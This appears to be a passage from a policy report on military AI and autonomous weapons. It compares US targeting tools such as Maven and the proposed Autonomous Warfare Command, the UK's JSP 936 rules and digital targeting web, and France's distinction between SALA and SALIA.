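Maven's Target Workbench handles the queue. It sorts and correlates intelligence while people approve the final action, according to Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), which argues that AI has changed how human judgment works in targeting without replacing it. As the table shows, staff who once assembled a case for each target from scattered reports now receive much of the case ready-made, so more of their work is checking it.

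The Pentagon has also connected Maven to Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which can sift written reports as well as images. During the 2026 war with Iran, the two systems suggested hundreds of targets and gave their precise locations, according to Washington Post reporting cited in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*.

CSET reports that about 20 people using Maven in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps could do targeting work that took about 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison covers only staff and output. It doesn't show whether the smaller team made fewer mistakes, and some of the 2,000 presumably spent their time checking one another's work.

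The same report also explores using this kind of software to resupply artillery units with ammunition and to plan each day's air missions. Air planners have worked to a 72-hour timetable for decades, and CSET thinks software could let them shorten it while keeping human judgment. Both uses would bring new risks as well as removing old ones.

Maven is becoming a permanent part of the US military. Every combatant command uses it, and in March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg set out plans to make it a "program of record", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A program of record has its own line in the defence budget, so Maven would no longer depend on short-term funding for experiments.

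Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions," the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ reported. US law holds commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions, but it sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain they may use AI. The Pentagon could therefore change the practice Hegseth described without asking Congress.

Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general who helped lead the Army's modernisation command, contrasted the US with China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. He told Schogol of the military news site Task & Purpose that those countries want AI to replace people, for instance in a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the US Navy's Phalanx gun can also fire automatically, though only at objects that behave like an incoming missile or aircraft.

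### The targeting doctrine that nobody can read

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a new edition of *Joint Targeting*, the doctrine that guides all the armed services in choosing and attacking targets. Bloomberg saw internal documents and reported on them in June. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report in French.

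Under existing procedures, a person starts each action. The new edition of the doctrine describes future systems in which AI could start some steps while a person supervises. According to the doctrine, this should speed up the handling of information and the preparation of operations, with military commanders still in charge of decisions.

The phrase reported from the doctrine, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", would cover actions with very different risks. If software notices a suspicious truck and turns a satellite towards it without being asked, a mistake wastes some of the satellite's time, but if software starts an attack that a person has a few seconds to cancel, a mistake can kill people. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's blog, quotes the phrase and concludes that commanders have already moved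 from initiating strikes to monitoring them. The quoted words don't support so strong a conclusion, and Amoussou describes the change as something the doctrine envisages for the future.

A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders control every engagement. This is reassuring about current tools, but it doesn't show what the doctrine would allow later tools to do.

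According to Wondrasek, the new edition also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, but offers no ethical guidelines for resolving them. The revision seems to have begun well before Hegseth's strategy, since a Joint Chiefs of Staff representative said it took several years and drew on recent operations and advances in AI.

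The only public edition of *Joint Targeting* dates from 2018, but official publications reflect some later changes. On 1 May 2026 the Air Force released a new version of its targeting doctrine, which incorporates updates from *Joint Targeting*. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) lists 50 revised definitions, new requirements for reducing and responding to civilian harm, and changes to the procedures for targets that turn up unexpectedly. Its summary of the targeting changes does not mention AI, although its summary of another doctrine released the same day, on weapons of mass destruction, does. The AI passages may be a small part of the joint text, or the Air Force may have left them out. The newsletter also does not give the date of the joint edition the Air Force used, so it may not be the April one.

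Directive 3000.09 appears to exclude much of the software used in headquarters, so the unpublished doctrine could become the main written guidance on how much a commander may delegate to that software.

### Replicator and its successors

The Pentagon has found it harder to field autonomous weapons in large numbers than to spread targeting software. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator initiative in August 2023 to offset China's numerical advantage in ships, missiles and troops. She aimed to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems in several domains, such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion on the initiative over two years.

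When the 24 months ended in August 2025, press reports put the number delivered in the hundreds. Some of the chosen systems were unreliable, too expensive, or too slow to build in quantity. Officials also had trouble finding software that could control large groups of drones from different manufacturers. Replicator got some weapons to the armed services sooner than normal purchasing would have, but it missed its main target by a wide margin.

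Its weapons were also less independent than the word "autonomous" suggests. The first one the Pentagon named was the Switchblade 600, a small drone that circles over an area and then dives into a target. Its operator watches through the drone's camera, picks the target and can call off the attack, which makes it semi-autonomous under the directive. The Pentagon used separate contracts to pay for software to make drones work together, and that software proved the most difficult part.

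In 2025 the Pentagon moved this work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. In January 2026 the group helped launch a $100 million prize contest for software that turns a commander's plain-language instructions into orders for many drones at once. Such contests produce prototypes, and winning one doesn't put a weapon into service.

The largest purchase by number is the Drone Dominance programme, which has a budget of about $1 billion. The Pentagon planned to buy 30,000 small attack drones in the first of four rounds, at about $5,000 each, and 150,000 in the last, at less than half that price. Military operators flew the competing drones in the first trials, in February 2026, so these are mostly weapons that a person steers to a target, like many of the drones in Ukraine. The totals are planned purchases, and are a poor guide to how many drones combat units have.

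By contrast, LUCAS is already in service. It is a long-range attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed and costs about $35,000. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, announced a squadron of them in December 2025 and first used them in combat against Iran in February 2026. The command described LUCAS as able to "operate autonomously", but that description would also fit a drone that flies itself to coordinates entered by a person. Central Command has not publicly claimed that LUCAS selects its own targets.

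People often use "autonomous" more loosely than the directive's definition allows. At *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel held about three months into the war, the moderator spoke of the US using some of its "new autonomous weapons" on the battlefield. A drone's range, price and lack of a pilot don't make it autonomous in the directive's sense.

Other projects are further from service or secret. Prototypes of the Air Force's uncrewed fighters, which it wants to fly alongside crewed jets, first flew in August and October 2025. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Project Maven, told a Carnegie Endowment interviewer about a secret programme to turn jet skis into autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, says Congress and the public often can't find out even which types of AI system the Pentagon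 is adopting, or how well they work. Any outside count of fielded autonomous weapons will therefore be incomplete.

Budgets give only a rough idea of scale. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous weapons and similar systems for 2026, according to the Brennan Center, and has allocated at least $75 billion to AI-driven programmes since 2016. The 2026 request covers systems with varying degrees of human involvement, so it doesn't show how much would go to weapons that select their own targets.

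Buying equipment also takes time after Congress approves the money. The January strategy relies partly on the large tax and spending law passed in 2025. Almost a year later, the Pentagon had committed only half of that law's defence money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee criticised the slow purchase of new technology and recommended about $92 billion more than the president's discretionary request for 2027. That sum covers drones and defences against them, but also munitions, shipbuilding and several other priorities.

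Responsibility for these drones has also been scattered. In mid-2026 Hegseth tried to fix part of the problem by creating a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). A few months later he proposed a much bigger reorganisation.

### The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the military argument for urgency in September 2026. He said US forces must assume that autonomous systems will hunt them and that enemies will jam their signals and track their movements in real time (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*).

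Two weeks later, on 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia. The command would bring the military's separate drone efforts under one headquarters led by a four-star officer, the highest rank in regular use. He wants it to have "service-like authorities". Normally the Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip forces, and the combatant commands use them in operations. The new command would do some of both, as US Special Operations Command already does, buying its own specialist equipment.

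A temporary team called Project Agincourt is designing the command. Hegseth named it after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger, heavily armoured French army. He compared the longbow to cheap drones that can defeat expensive weapons. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has led the development of uncrewed boats and aircraft, is chief operating officer. Both report directly to Hegseth.

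Their memo of 30 November gives the command until 1 October 2027 to reach "initial operational capability", the point at which it can begin to do its job in a limited way. According to Vincent, who obtained the memo, by 4 December 2026 the team was to send guidance to the armed forces and tell the services to set up career fields for robotics. It must also consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, and the Pentagon must send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027.

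The command does not yet exist, although the memo describes its mission as approved. Vincent notes that a new unified combatant command must be authorised by law. Congress would also have to fund it, and the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass the legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could probably put existing drone programmes under one leader this way. But he can delegate only powers he already has, so the resulting headquarters might be much weaker than the one he announced.

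The mission statement focuses on building affordable uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone costs. If the command gets its own buying powers, that could also change how Directive 3000.09 works, because the same headquarters could seek approval for an autonomous weapon and then use it in combat. The command would then have a direct operational interest in how broad that approval is.

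## What does the UK allow, and what is it fielding?

The UK is building its own targeting network, but it has no equivalent of Directive 3000.09's list of exempt weapons or its two rounds of senior approval. British policy rests on the UK Ministry of Defence's June 2022 statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, and a November 2024 rulebook that tells staff how to apply it. Both cover all of the ministry's AI, from personnel software to missiles, and neither bans any type of weapon by name.

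The statement doesn't rule out AI in weapons, but it requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". Much of the later argument has been about what that phrase allows.

### Control without approving each attack

The ministry gives two examples of human involvement. A person could supervise the weapon in real time or control it by setting its operational parameters, such as the area it may search, how long it may stay there and what kinds of object it may attack. If commanders rely on parameters, nobody has to approve or watch individual attacks.

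The ministry defends this by saying that a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, for example, may need a defence that fires faster than a person could react. British forces already use a weapon of this general kind, the Phalanx gun, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office.

A missile over open water is the easiest case, but the same phrase also covers a drone looking for vehicles near a town. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Government, 2024) says officials would distinguish such cases by considering the weapon's purpose, its surroundings, the likely threats and the risk that it behaves in unintended ways. Fighting at sea or fast air defence might justify more autonomy than fighting in a crowded city. The response sets no limit on area, duration or error rate, so two commanders could choose very different limits for the same drone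 and both comply.

The government also defines human involvement broadly, to include every point in a system's life at which qualified people influence, direct or limit what it does. This covers testing and training, targeting procedures during an operation, and investigations afterwards.

One reasonable argument for this is that an engineer who decides what the software will recognise as a rocket launcher may affect more attacks than an operator glancing at a screen. But the engineer can't know that a bus has just driven onto a bridge the weapon is about to hit. A long record of earlier decisions could make a weapon look well controlled even when nobody can intervene in the attack.

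### Five ethical principles

The 2022 statement also sets five principles for every use of AI in the ministry:

- Human-centricity: staff must assess how a system affects people, including service personnel, civilians and the targets of attacks.
- Responsibility: particular people must be responsible for a system, with defined means of controlling it throughout its life.
- Understanding: the people who work with a system must understand it and its outputs well enough for their role.
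- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible must look for unintended bias and harm and reduce them, including when a system changes or moves to a new setting.
- Reliability: systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

Much of this is general enough to apply to a hospital or a bank. The responsibility principle matters most for weapons, because it forbids anyone to deploy a system without clear lines of accountability. The person who would be responsible for the risk must also not accept that responsibility unless satisfied that they can control the system to a degree that matches its dangers, which gives an individual officer grounds to refuse. The human-centricity principle could be used to argue for or against a weapon, since the ministry adds that there may be a strong ethical case for using AI where it leads to a better outcome.

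The ministry consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months and set up an ethics advisory panel. One member was Richard Moyes, managing director of Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article on weapon reviews. However, the panel had no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons, the subject closest to Moyes's own work.

### What Britain means by "fully autonomous"

An annex to the statement says that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. How much this promise restricts the UK depends on the definition of "fully autonomous", which has changed.

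Older British doctrine described an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action without depending on human oversight. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, told a House of Lords inquiry that this seemed to cover only weapons controlled by highly sophisticated AI that might emerge in the future. Under that definition, the radar-hunting Harpy drone would not have counted as an autonomous weapon if Britain had bought it, because it cannot understand intent. Watts noted in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that the Ministry of Defence later withdrew the doctrine publication containing the definition.

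The 2022 annex instead sets a test based on what people do. It rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. This is an improvement because existing weapons could fail the test.

It is also circular. Once officials judge the human involvement in a weapon appropriate, the weapon no longer counts as fully autonomous, whatever it does after launch. Britain's denial is therefore a judgment about its own procedures, which outsiders can't check by examining the weapons.

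### What the House of Lords asked for

The Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. The government replied in February 2024. It accepted much of the report's language about human control but resisted several of its specific demands.

| The committee's recommendation | The government's reply |
|---|---|
| Define "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Refused |
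| Build meaningful human control into all AI-enabled autonomous weapons | Agreed, with controls that vary by weapon and context |
| Train operators well enough to override a weapon | Agreed, but said operators need less technical knowledge than engineers |
| Show Parliament that legal reviews work for weapons that keep learning, and set thresholds for a new review | Said a new review would be appropriate after material changes, but set no thresholds |
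| Publish annual spending on AI in defence | Made no commitment, because AI costs are hard to separate from those of larger programmes |
| Work for a swift international agreement that prohibits weapons unable to comply with the law | Argued that existing law is effective, and preferred to continue talks under the CCW |
| Engage with the public on autonomous weapons | Said defence does not usually consult the public at large, and pointed to its work with experts and at events |
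| Publish the ethics panel's papers and extend its work to autonomous weapons | Promised to publish minutes and membership, and said the panel's remit already covered weapons |

The committee's proposed definition of a fully autonomous weapon was close to the Pentagon's, but covered only the use of lethal force. The government feared that any official definition would become the starting point for a treaty banning some types of weapon, at a time when Russia was at war in Ukraine. It also objected that a definition based on what a weapon can do would include systems whose users never let them act autonomously.

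The objection about capability has some merit, since a Patriot battery in manual mode does not choose its own targets. The fear that a definition would lead to a ban is less convincing, because the Pentagon has published a definition since 2012 and has never accepted a ban. Without a definition, members of Parliament have no agreed way to tell which British weapons the debate covers. The committee also thought the lack of a definition made it harder for Britain to participate fully in international talks.

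The reply about the ethics panel is also odd, because if autonomous weapons were already within the panel's remit, the ministry chose not to use it when writing the 2022 policy on them.

The committee also criticised the ministry's pay, finding that it offered AI specialists about half what commercial employers did. The government conceded that it might not be able to compete directly. The pay gap is a problem for safety as well as recruitment, because the ministry needs staff who can tell when a supplier's claims about a weapon are wrong.

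### The 2024 rulebook

The government had told the Lords that it would soon publish detailed rules for putting its principles into practice. Those rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936).

A Lords question in September 2022, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), asked about plans to give officers guidance on which weapons, practices and uses were acceptable. JSP 936 does not list these. It makes compliance depend on how a system does its job, on the grounds that a team could deliver the same concept well or badly. The ministry accepts that some concepts may be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it "much more likely" that a team can succeed by following the process, if necessary by changing the system or how people use it.

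The rulebook is more specific about accountability. Each of the ministry's main organisations, such as the Army and the Royal Navy, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must make sure that all its AI projects have proper checks and must identify any trade-off between ethical risk and military effectiveness. When a system passes from developers to users, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. Each organisation's board must also send the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, a yearly statement of ethical assurance with auditable evidence.

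Project teams give each use of AI an ethical risk rating based on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The rating determines who must approve the project:

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which can delegate the decision |

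Teams rate the residual risk, meaning the risk that would remain if all the safeguards were in place and working as intended. This is sensible for a weapon that has been thoroughly tested, but early in a project the safeguards may exist only on paper. A team that is too optimistic about them could rate a dangerous weapon as moderate risk and keep the decision within its own organisation.

The ministry gives "special attention" to AI that applies physical force and to novel or contentious uses. Teams must refer these projects to its Defence AI and Autonomy Unit if the ethical risk is high enough to need attention at the top of the department. An autonomous weapon therefore doesn't automatically go to a minister, or even to the second permanent secretary.

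JSP 936 also adds a condition to the 2022 phrase, requiring context-appropriate human involvement that "achieves meaningful human control over the operation and effects of the autonomous system". An operator who presses a button without understanding what the software has found is involved in the attack but hardly in control of it. The rulebook doesn't define meaningful human control, so the condition makes the standard tighter only if reviewers treat it that way.

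Some of the more technical requirements make control easier to check. Teams must work out which tasks people do and which software does in every mode of operation, and show that people remain in control of the system's effects. They must define the conditions in which the AI can work reliably, test it at and beyond the edges of those conditions, and have measures to keep its behaviour within bounds, such as limits on place, time or function. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

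The ministry acknowledges that it can't yet do all this. A cover note describes the rulebook as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that can't comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. This flexibility is understandable in a new system of rules, but it makes it hard to tell from the text alone how strictly the ministry applies them.

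### The digital targeting web

The government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review called for greater use of autonomy and AI in conventional forces, and ministers accepted all 62 of its recommendations. In June 2025 they announced more than £4 billion for autonomous systems. In September they agreed a partnership with Palantir, the American developer of Maven, that could put up to £750 million into AI technology. Under JSP 936, the responsible officers must be satisfied that foreign software meets British policy before the armed forces use it.

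The government has announced £1 billion for the digital targeting web, the review's main targeting project. POST describes the web as a series of connected systems in which "sensors" detect a threat, "deciders" judge what it is and how to respond, and "effectors" carry out the response.

In one of POST's hypothetical examples, a Royal Navy ship detects enemy drones approaching a British base on an island. It shoots some down, but others get through. Data about the remaining drones goes automatically to a nearby headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order an RAF jet to destroy them. Troops at the base receive the same information and prepare their own defences. In another example, a ground radar picks up a possible tank. The system alerts a commander that a surveillance drone is close enough to check, then matches the tank to the best weapon nearby.

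People make the decisions in both examples, so the web is a decision-support system. JSP 936 covers such software, while Directive 3000.09 appears to exclude much of it. But one of the most relevant protections is optional. Under JSP 936, an expert "should" check AI output that supports an important or risky decision, where "should" means the practice is recommended and "must" would make it compulsory.

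How thoroughly staff can check targets will depend on how many there are. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, mentions a European general who wants to identify 3,000 a day, or one every 29 seconds around the clock. A large staff could still examine each one properly, but not if the software is meant to let a small staff do the work.

The government promised a first usable version of the web in 2026 and delivery in 2027, with further development after that. The timetable looks ambitious because the web depends on old systems that were never designed to work together and on the Digital Backbone, a separate programme for shared data and computing that has been running behind schedule. The UK Government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) lists problems for the project to solve, including the basic one of moving data securely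 between scattered and isolated locations.

RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain’s Digital Targeting Web* calls the web a "broad conceptual framing" for work across the armed forces. That makes it difficult to say when the web will be finished, or whether a particular delay has held it up.

Funding was also uncertain because it depended on the Defence Investment Plan, which the government published in the summer of 2026 after long delays. The plan gives a supporting role to a new Uncrewed Systems Centre in Swindon, a 545,000-square-foot site for developing and testing drones, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026).

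### Project Asgard

The Army's part of the web is Project Asgard, which the ministry announced in October 2024. It is meant to help soldiers find and attack targets from much greater distances. An infantry brigade had already tried out machine learning in Estonia in 2021, using it to process data and speed up its planning. Asgard goes further by connecting such software to the choice of targets.

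The Army took a prototype to Estonia in 2025 for Hedgehog, a NATO exercise, and plans to upgrade the system in stages beyond 2026. POST reports no results from the exercise. To judge the prototype, an outsider would need to know how many targets it found, how many it got wrong, and how long soldiers spent checking each one.

In January 2026 the ministry went ahead with the next phase, naming 26 companies that will develop decision-support software for Asgard under a four-year deal, according to Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*. They include the American firm Anduril, Germany's Helsing and established arms companies such as QinetiQ and Leonardo.

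Drone Wars UK, which researches military drones and campaigns against them, argues in *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* that faster targeting reduces people to "merely rubber-stamping the output of the machine". This is a prediction about how soldiers will behave. It could prove right, but the published account of the Estonian trial contains no evidence either way.

The group called the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness", according to Computer Weekly. That seems too harsh a criticism of JSP 936, which names accountable people and requires particular tests. The criticism is fairer when applied to the phrase "context-appropriate", which does little to help an outsider predict what the ministry would refuse to build.

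### Al Carns and the human in the loop

In May 2026 the armed forces minister, Al Carns, made the policy sound less settled. He said there must be a human in the loop, but also that armed forces need to be able to remove that person if circumstances demand it, as Charles Clover reported in the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* (30 May). Carns's reason was that Britain's adversaries would not care about having a human in the loop.

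Carns said this was consistent with government policy. He was right about approval, because the 2022 statement already allows a weapon to attack within set parameters without a person approving each strike. He said some British missiles can already fly forward, identify targets and hit them. The 2022 policy does not require humans always to choose targets, although Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) said officials were considering whether to lift such a requirement.

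The Financial Times also reported that some officials want human involvement to be optional. Making it optional would contradict the 2022 statement and a 2024 British submission to the UN, which said that no state should develop or deploy weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement. Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that removing people from targeting decisions could put significant pressure on the legal rules for responsibility and civilian protection.

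Carns was speaking after a drone industry meeting in Riga, Latvia. Earlier that month, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility had hit one in Latvia by mistake. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed another theory, that the drones locked on to the wrong facility autonomously, possibly after being jammed. The cause is unproven, but the theory shows the weakness of control through parameters, because a geographical limit offers little protection if the weapon can no longer determine its location.

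Policy does not appear to have changed since. In February 2026, before Carns spoke, the government had begun reviewing the regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence, saying they must be "updated to be fit for the current era of threat". Carns and the defence secretary, John Healey, later resigned over defence investment. Carns argued in IBTimes UK's *Outgoing Armed Forces Minister Says UK Military Is Buying Weapons* that Britain was still spending too much on traditional equipment and too little on drones and autonomous systems. Drone Wars UK reports that by September the country had its third defence secretary of the year, Wes Streeting, and a new prime minister, Andy Burnham.

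The new government wants more military AI. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, wrote in October that it had "doubled down" on its ambitions. Answering a member of Parliament that month, the Foreign Office repeated the commitment to safe, legal and ethical use and mentioned no new rule on human involvement (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). In November, Burnham called for countries to agree that people must always control AI, but this is a diplomatic proposal and does not change the Ministry of Defence's rules on weapons.

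Ministers may be able to loosen those rules without announcing a new doctrine. They could do so through a review of JSP 936, which is due at least every two years, with the first due by around November 2026. Because JSP 936 leaves the meaning of "context-appropriate" open, officials could also accept less supervision for a particular weapon without changing the text.

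## What does France allow, and what is it fielding?

Like Britain, France has promised not to have fully autonomous weapons, but the two governments define the term differently. Britain doesn't count a weapon as fully autonomous if officials judge that people are suitably involved in its use, whereas France decides by whether the weapon can go beyond the limits its commander has set.

Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, promised in April 2019 that "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day." In January 2020 the ministry created the Defence Ethics Committee and asked it for advice on lethal autonomous weapons. The committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) defined the terms that French politicians still use.

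### SALA and SALIA

In its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), the Comité d'éthique de la défense, France's defence ethics committee, sorts weapons with decision-making software into two groups. France rejects SALA, *systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (lethal autonomous weapon systems). It permits SALIA, *systèmes d'armes létaux intégrant de l'autonomie* (lethal weapon systems incorporating autonomy), on conditions. The official English version calls the permitted group "partially autonomous", but the French name has no word for "partially".

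A SALA has two defining features. Its programming lets it change its own operating rules "au-delà du cadre d'emploi fixé initialement" (beyond the framework of use set at the start). It can also compute a decision and act on it without a human commander assessing the situation. Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt rocket launchers in one wood. The drone would be a SALA if its software could, after it found none, send it to the next valley to attack supply lorries.

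A commander using a SALIA first assesses the situation, then assigns the weapon tasks within limits of time and space. These tasks can include identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging a target. The weapon must also have safeguards against failure and misuse, and against commanders giving up their duties to assess the situation and report on it. The same drone could be a SALIA if it could not leave the wood, operate past its hour or change the type of target.

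Simpler devices belong to neither group. A naval mine that explodes when it senses a warship is merely automated, in the committee's terms, because it has one main sensor and one reaction.

The rejected category is very narrow. The committee notes that existing French definitions describe fully autonomous systems as ones that "do not yet exist". Some experts consider a machine that changes its own programming a contradiction in terms, since a person must have programmed it to do so. According to a 2020 report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, such a weapon held no operational interest for the armed forces. France therefore gave up little by renouncing SALA, although the committee thought that other countries or terrorist groups might build them in the medium term.

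The 2020 report's much wider definition covered weapons "capable of choosing and engaging a target on their own" in a changing environment. That definition would probably make the drone that stays in its wood a SALA. The committee instead borrowed its idea of autonomy from robotics, where a machine makes its own calculations but follows specifications set by people. That choice moved many weapons from the forbidden category to the permitted one.

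### Why France rejects one and accepts the other

Most of the committee's objections to SALA concern obedience. The French constitution requires the country's leaders to be free to direct the armed forces, a principle called "nécessaire libre disposition de la force armée". A weapon that could change its own mission would reduce that freedom and break the chain of command. The committee also thought that SALA would contradict French soldiers' values, such as honour and the controlled use of force, and could cause an identity crisis in the ranks. It wants France to refuse to make, export or use these weapons.

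The committee also doubted that a SALA could reliably follow the law of armed conflict. Its example is an armed person with an adult's build and a childlike face who threatens a soldier. Soldiers don't always resolve that dilemma the same way, so it would be very hard to write a program to resolve it.

The objections about obedience don't apply to a weapon that cannot exceed its orders. The legal objection to SALA could also apply to SALIA, because a SALIA's software could misjudge the same armed person. The committee's definition does not limit SALIA to attacking equipment, whereas the Pentagon limits its exemptions from senior review to weapons that attack equipment.

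Despite this, the committee accepts SALIA mainly because, as Britain also argues, some attacks come too fast for people to decide on each shot. It also expects SALIA to guard bases without tiring, keep soldiers away from danger and, in some cases, make strikes more precise.

It also listed serious risks. Soldiers could come to trust the machine blindly or lose confidence in their ability to take over. Political leaders might be tempted to use force in doubtful cases because no French lives were at stake. In response, the committee permitted these weapons only under certain conditions.

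### The conditions on a SALIA

The most important conditions concern the commander's authority over the mission:

- For every mission, commanders must set a framework that covers the target or objective, the limits of area and time, other constraints and the rules of engagement.
- The weapon must never operate without this framework or be able to depart from it unless the chain of command intervenes.
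- Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel the mission.
- One SALIA must not be able to give another a mission outside the original framework without the command's approval.

A commander may need to change the framework in the middle of a battle. The English text requires explicit approval "in any urgent operational situation". The French wording, "quelle que soit l'urgence" (however urgent the situation), is firmer. Even during an enemy attack, a weapon would therefore not be allowed to widen its search area without approval.

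The committee also recognised that soldiers might ignore the rules, so it wrote that the line between SALA and SALIA must rest on technical and organisational safeguards as well as on people using the weapon properly. A crew's promise to keep a drone in the wood would not be enough. This makes the French test easier to check than the British one for an inspector with access to the software.

The conditions are less strict about how a person stops the weapon. Emergency deactivation is required only where appropriate. The committee suggests other methods, including constant communication, tracking, an order to return to base, and self-destruction if the link fails, but it doesn't require any particular one. A drone that kept searching after jamming had cut its radio link could therefore still meet the conditions, as long as it stayed within its framework. But nobody could then cancel the mission,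 so the chain of command couldn't use the authority reserved for it.

The committee says machine learning should be done offline, so that engineers keep control of the data and of changes to the system. But its formal recommendation is only to specify the conditions under which a weapon may learn during a mission. It also refuses to rule out "exceptional cases" in which going beyond the specifications might give an advantage that commanders would accept. A government that wanted more autonomy could use that passage to justify it.

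### Can a SALIA choose its own target?

The 2021 opinion appears to allow this, since it lets commanders assign both identification and engagement to a SALIA. In discussing accidents with such weapons, the committee cites the Phalanx gun, which it says can select and destroy targets without human intervention within a limited, predetermined framework. It raises the problem of tracing responsibility after a mistake, but does not suggest that France should give up such guns.

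The conditions don't make clear whether the commander must choose the specific target. The French text requires the commander to set the "objectif à atteindre", which the official English version translates as "target to be reached". That might mean one particular launcher. But "objectif" can also mean the aim of a mission, such as "destroy the launchers in this wood", which would leave the weapon to pick which launcher to hit. The second reading fits better with allowing the weapon to identify and classify targets.

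French parliamentarians interpret the distinction differently. A report for the Senate's defence committee, *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle* (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026), places the operator of a SALIA "sur la boucle" (on the loop). The operator sets the limits beforehand but need not approve each attack. A report for the National Assembly's European affairs committee, *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (n° 2748)* (Pribetich, 2026), describes the final decision to engage as a human prerogative. On that account, the drone could find the launcher but would need human approval before firing.

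The Senate version is closer to the 2021 text, but its English summary, *The drone war* (2026), doesn't apply it consistently. The summary gives fire-and-forget missiles as proof that SALIA already exist, but adds that nobody can redirect these missiles in flight, which leaves a person little to supervise. The example also doesn't settle the question of target selection, because a person normally picks the missile's target before launch.

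France defends this line by arguing that every attack still depends on a human decision, because a commander has assessed the situation, set the limits and accepted responsibility for what happens within them. In the committee's view, machines cannot bear responsibility, so the law can still hold the people who authorised the weapon responsible. One committee member argued in War on the Rocks that partially autonomous weapons could be ethically acceptable under certain conditions, but fully autonomous ones could not.

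The distinction addresses the fear of weapons escaping their orders well, but it is less effective against the fear that a weapon will misread what it sees, because the commander's assessment may be an hour old when the drone fires. If a family has since taken shelter beside the launcher, the drone could kill them while staying within its framework. How much the distinction protects civilians depends on how tightly commanders draw the limits, and the opinion sets no maximum area or duration.

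Pribetich objects instead that the distinction is too formal and open to circumvention, because governments could build weapons that only just qualify as permitted and switch them to greater autonomy once a war began. The committee anticipated part of this. It says commanders may change a weapon's mission freely, but changing its field of employment must follow a regulated technical process. It is unclear whether that process would still be followed in the first weeks of a major war, and Pribetich thinks governments under pressure would certainly make the switch.

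### What changed in the 2025 opinion

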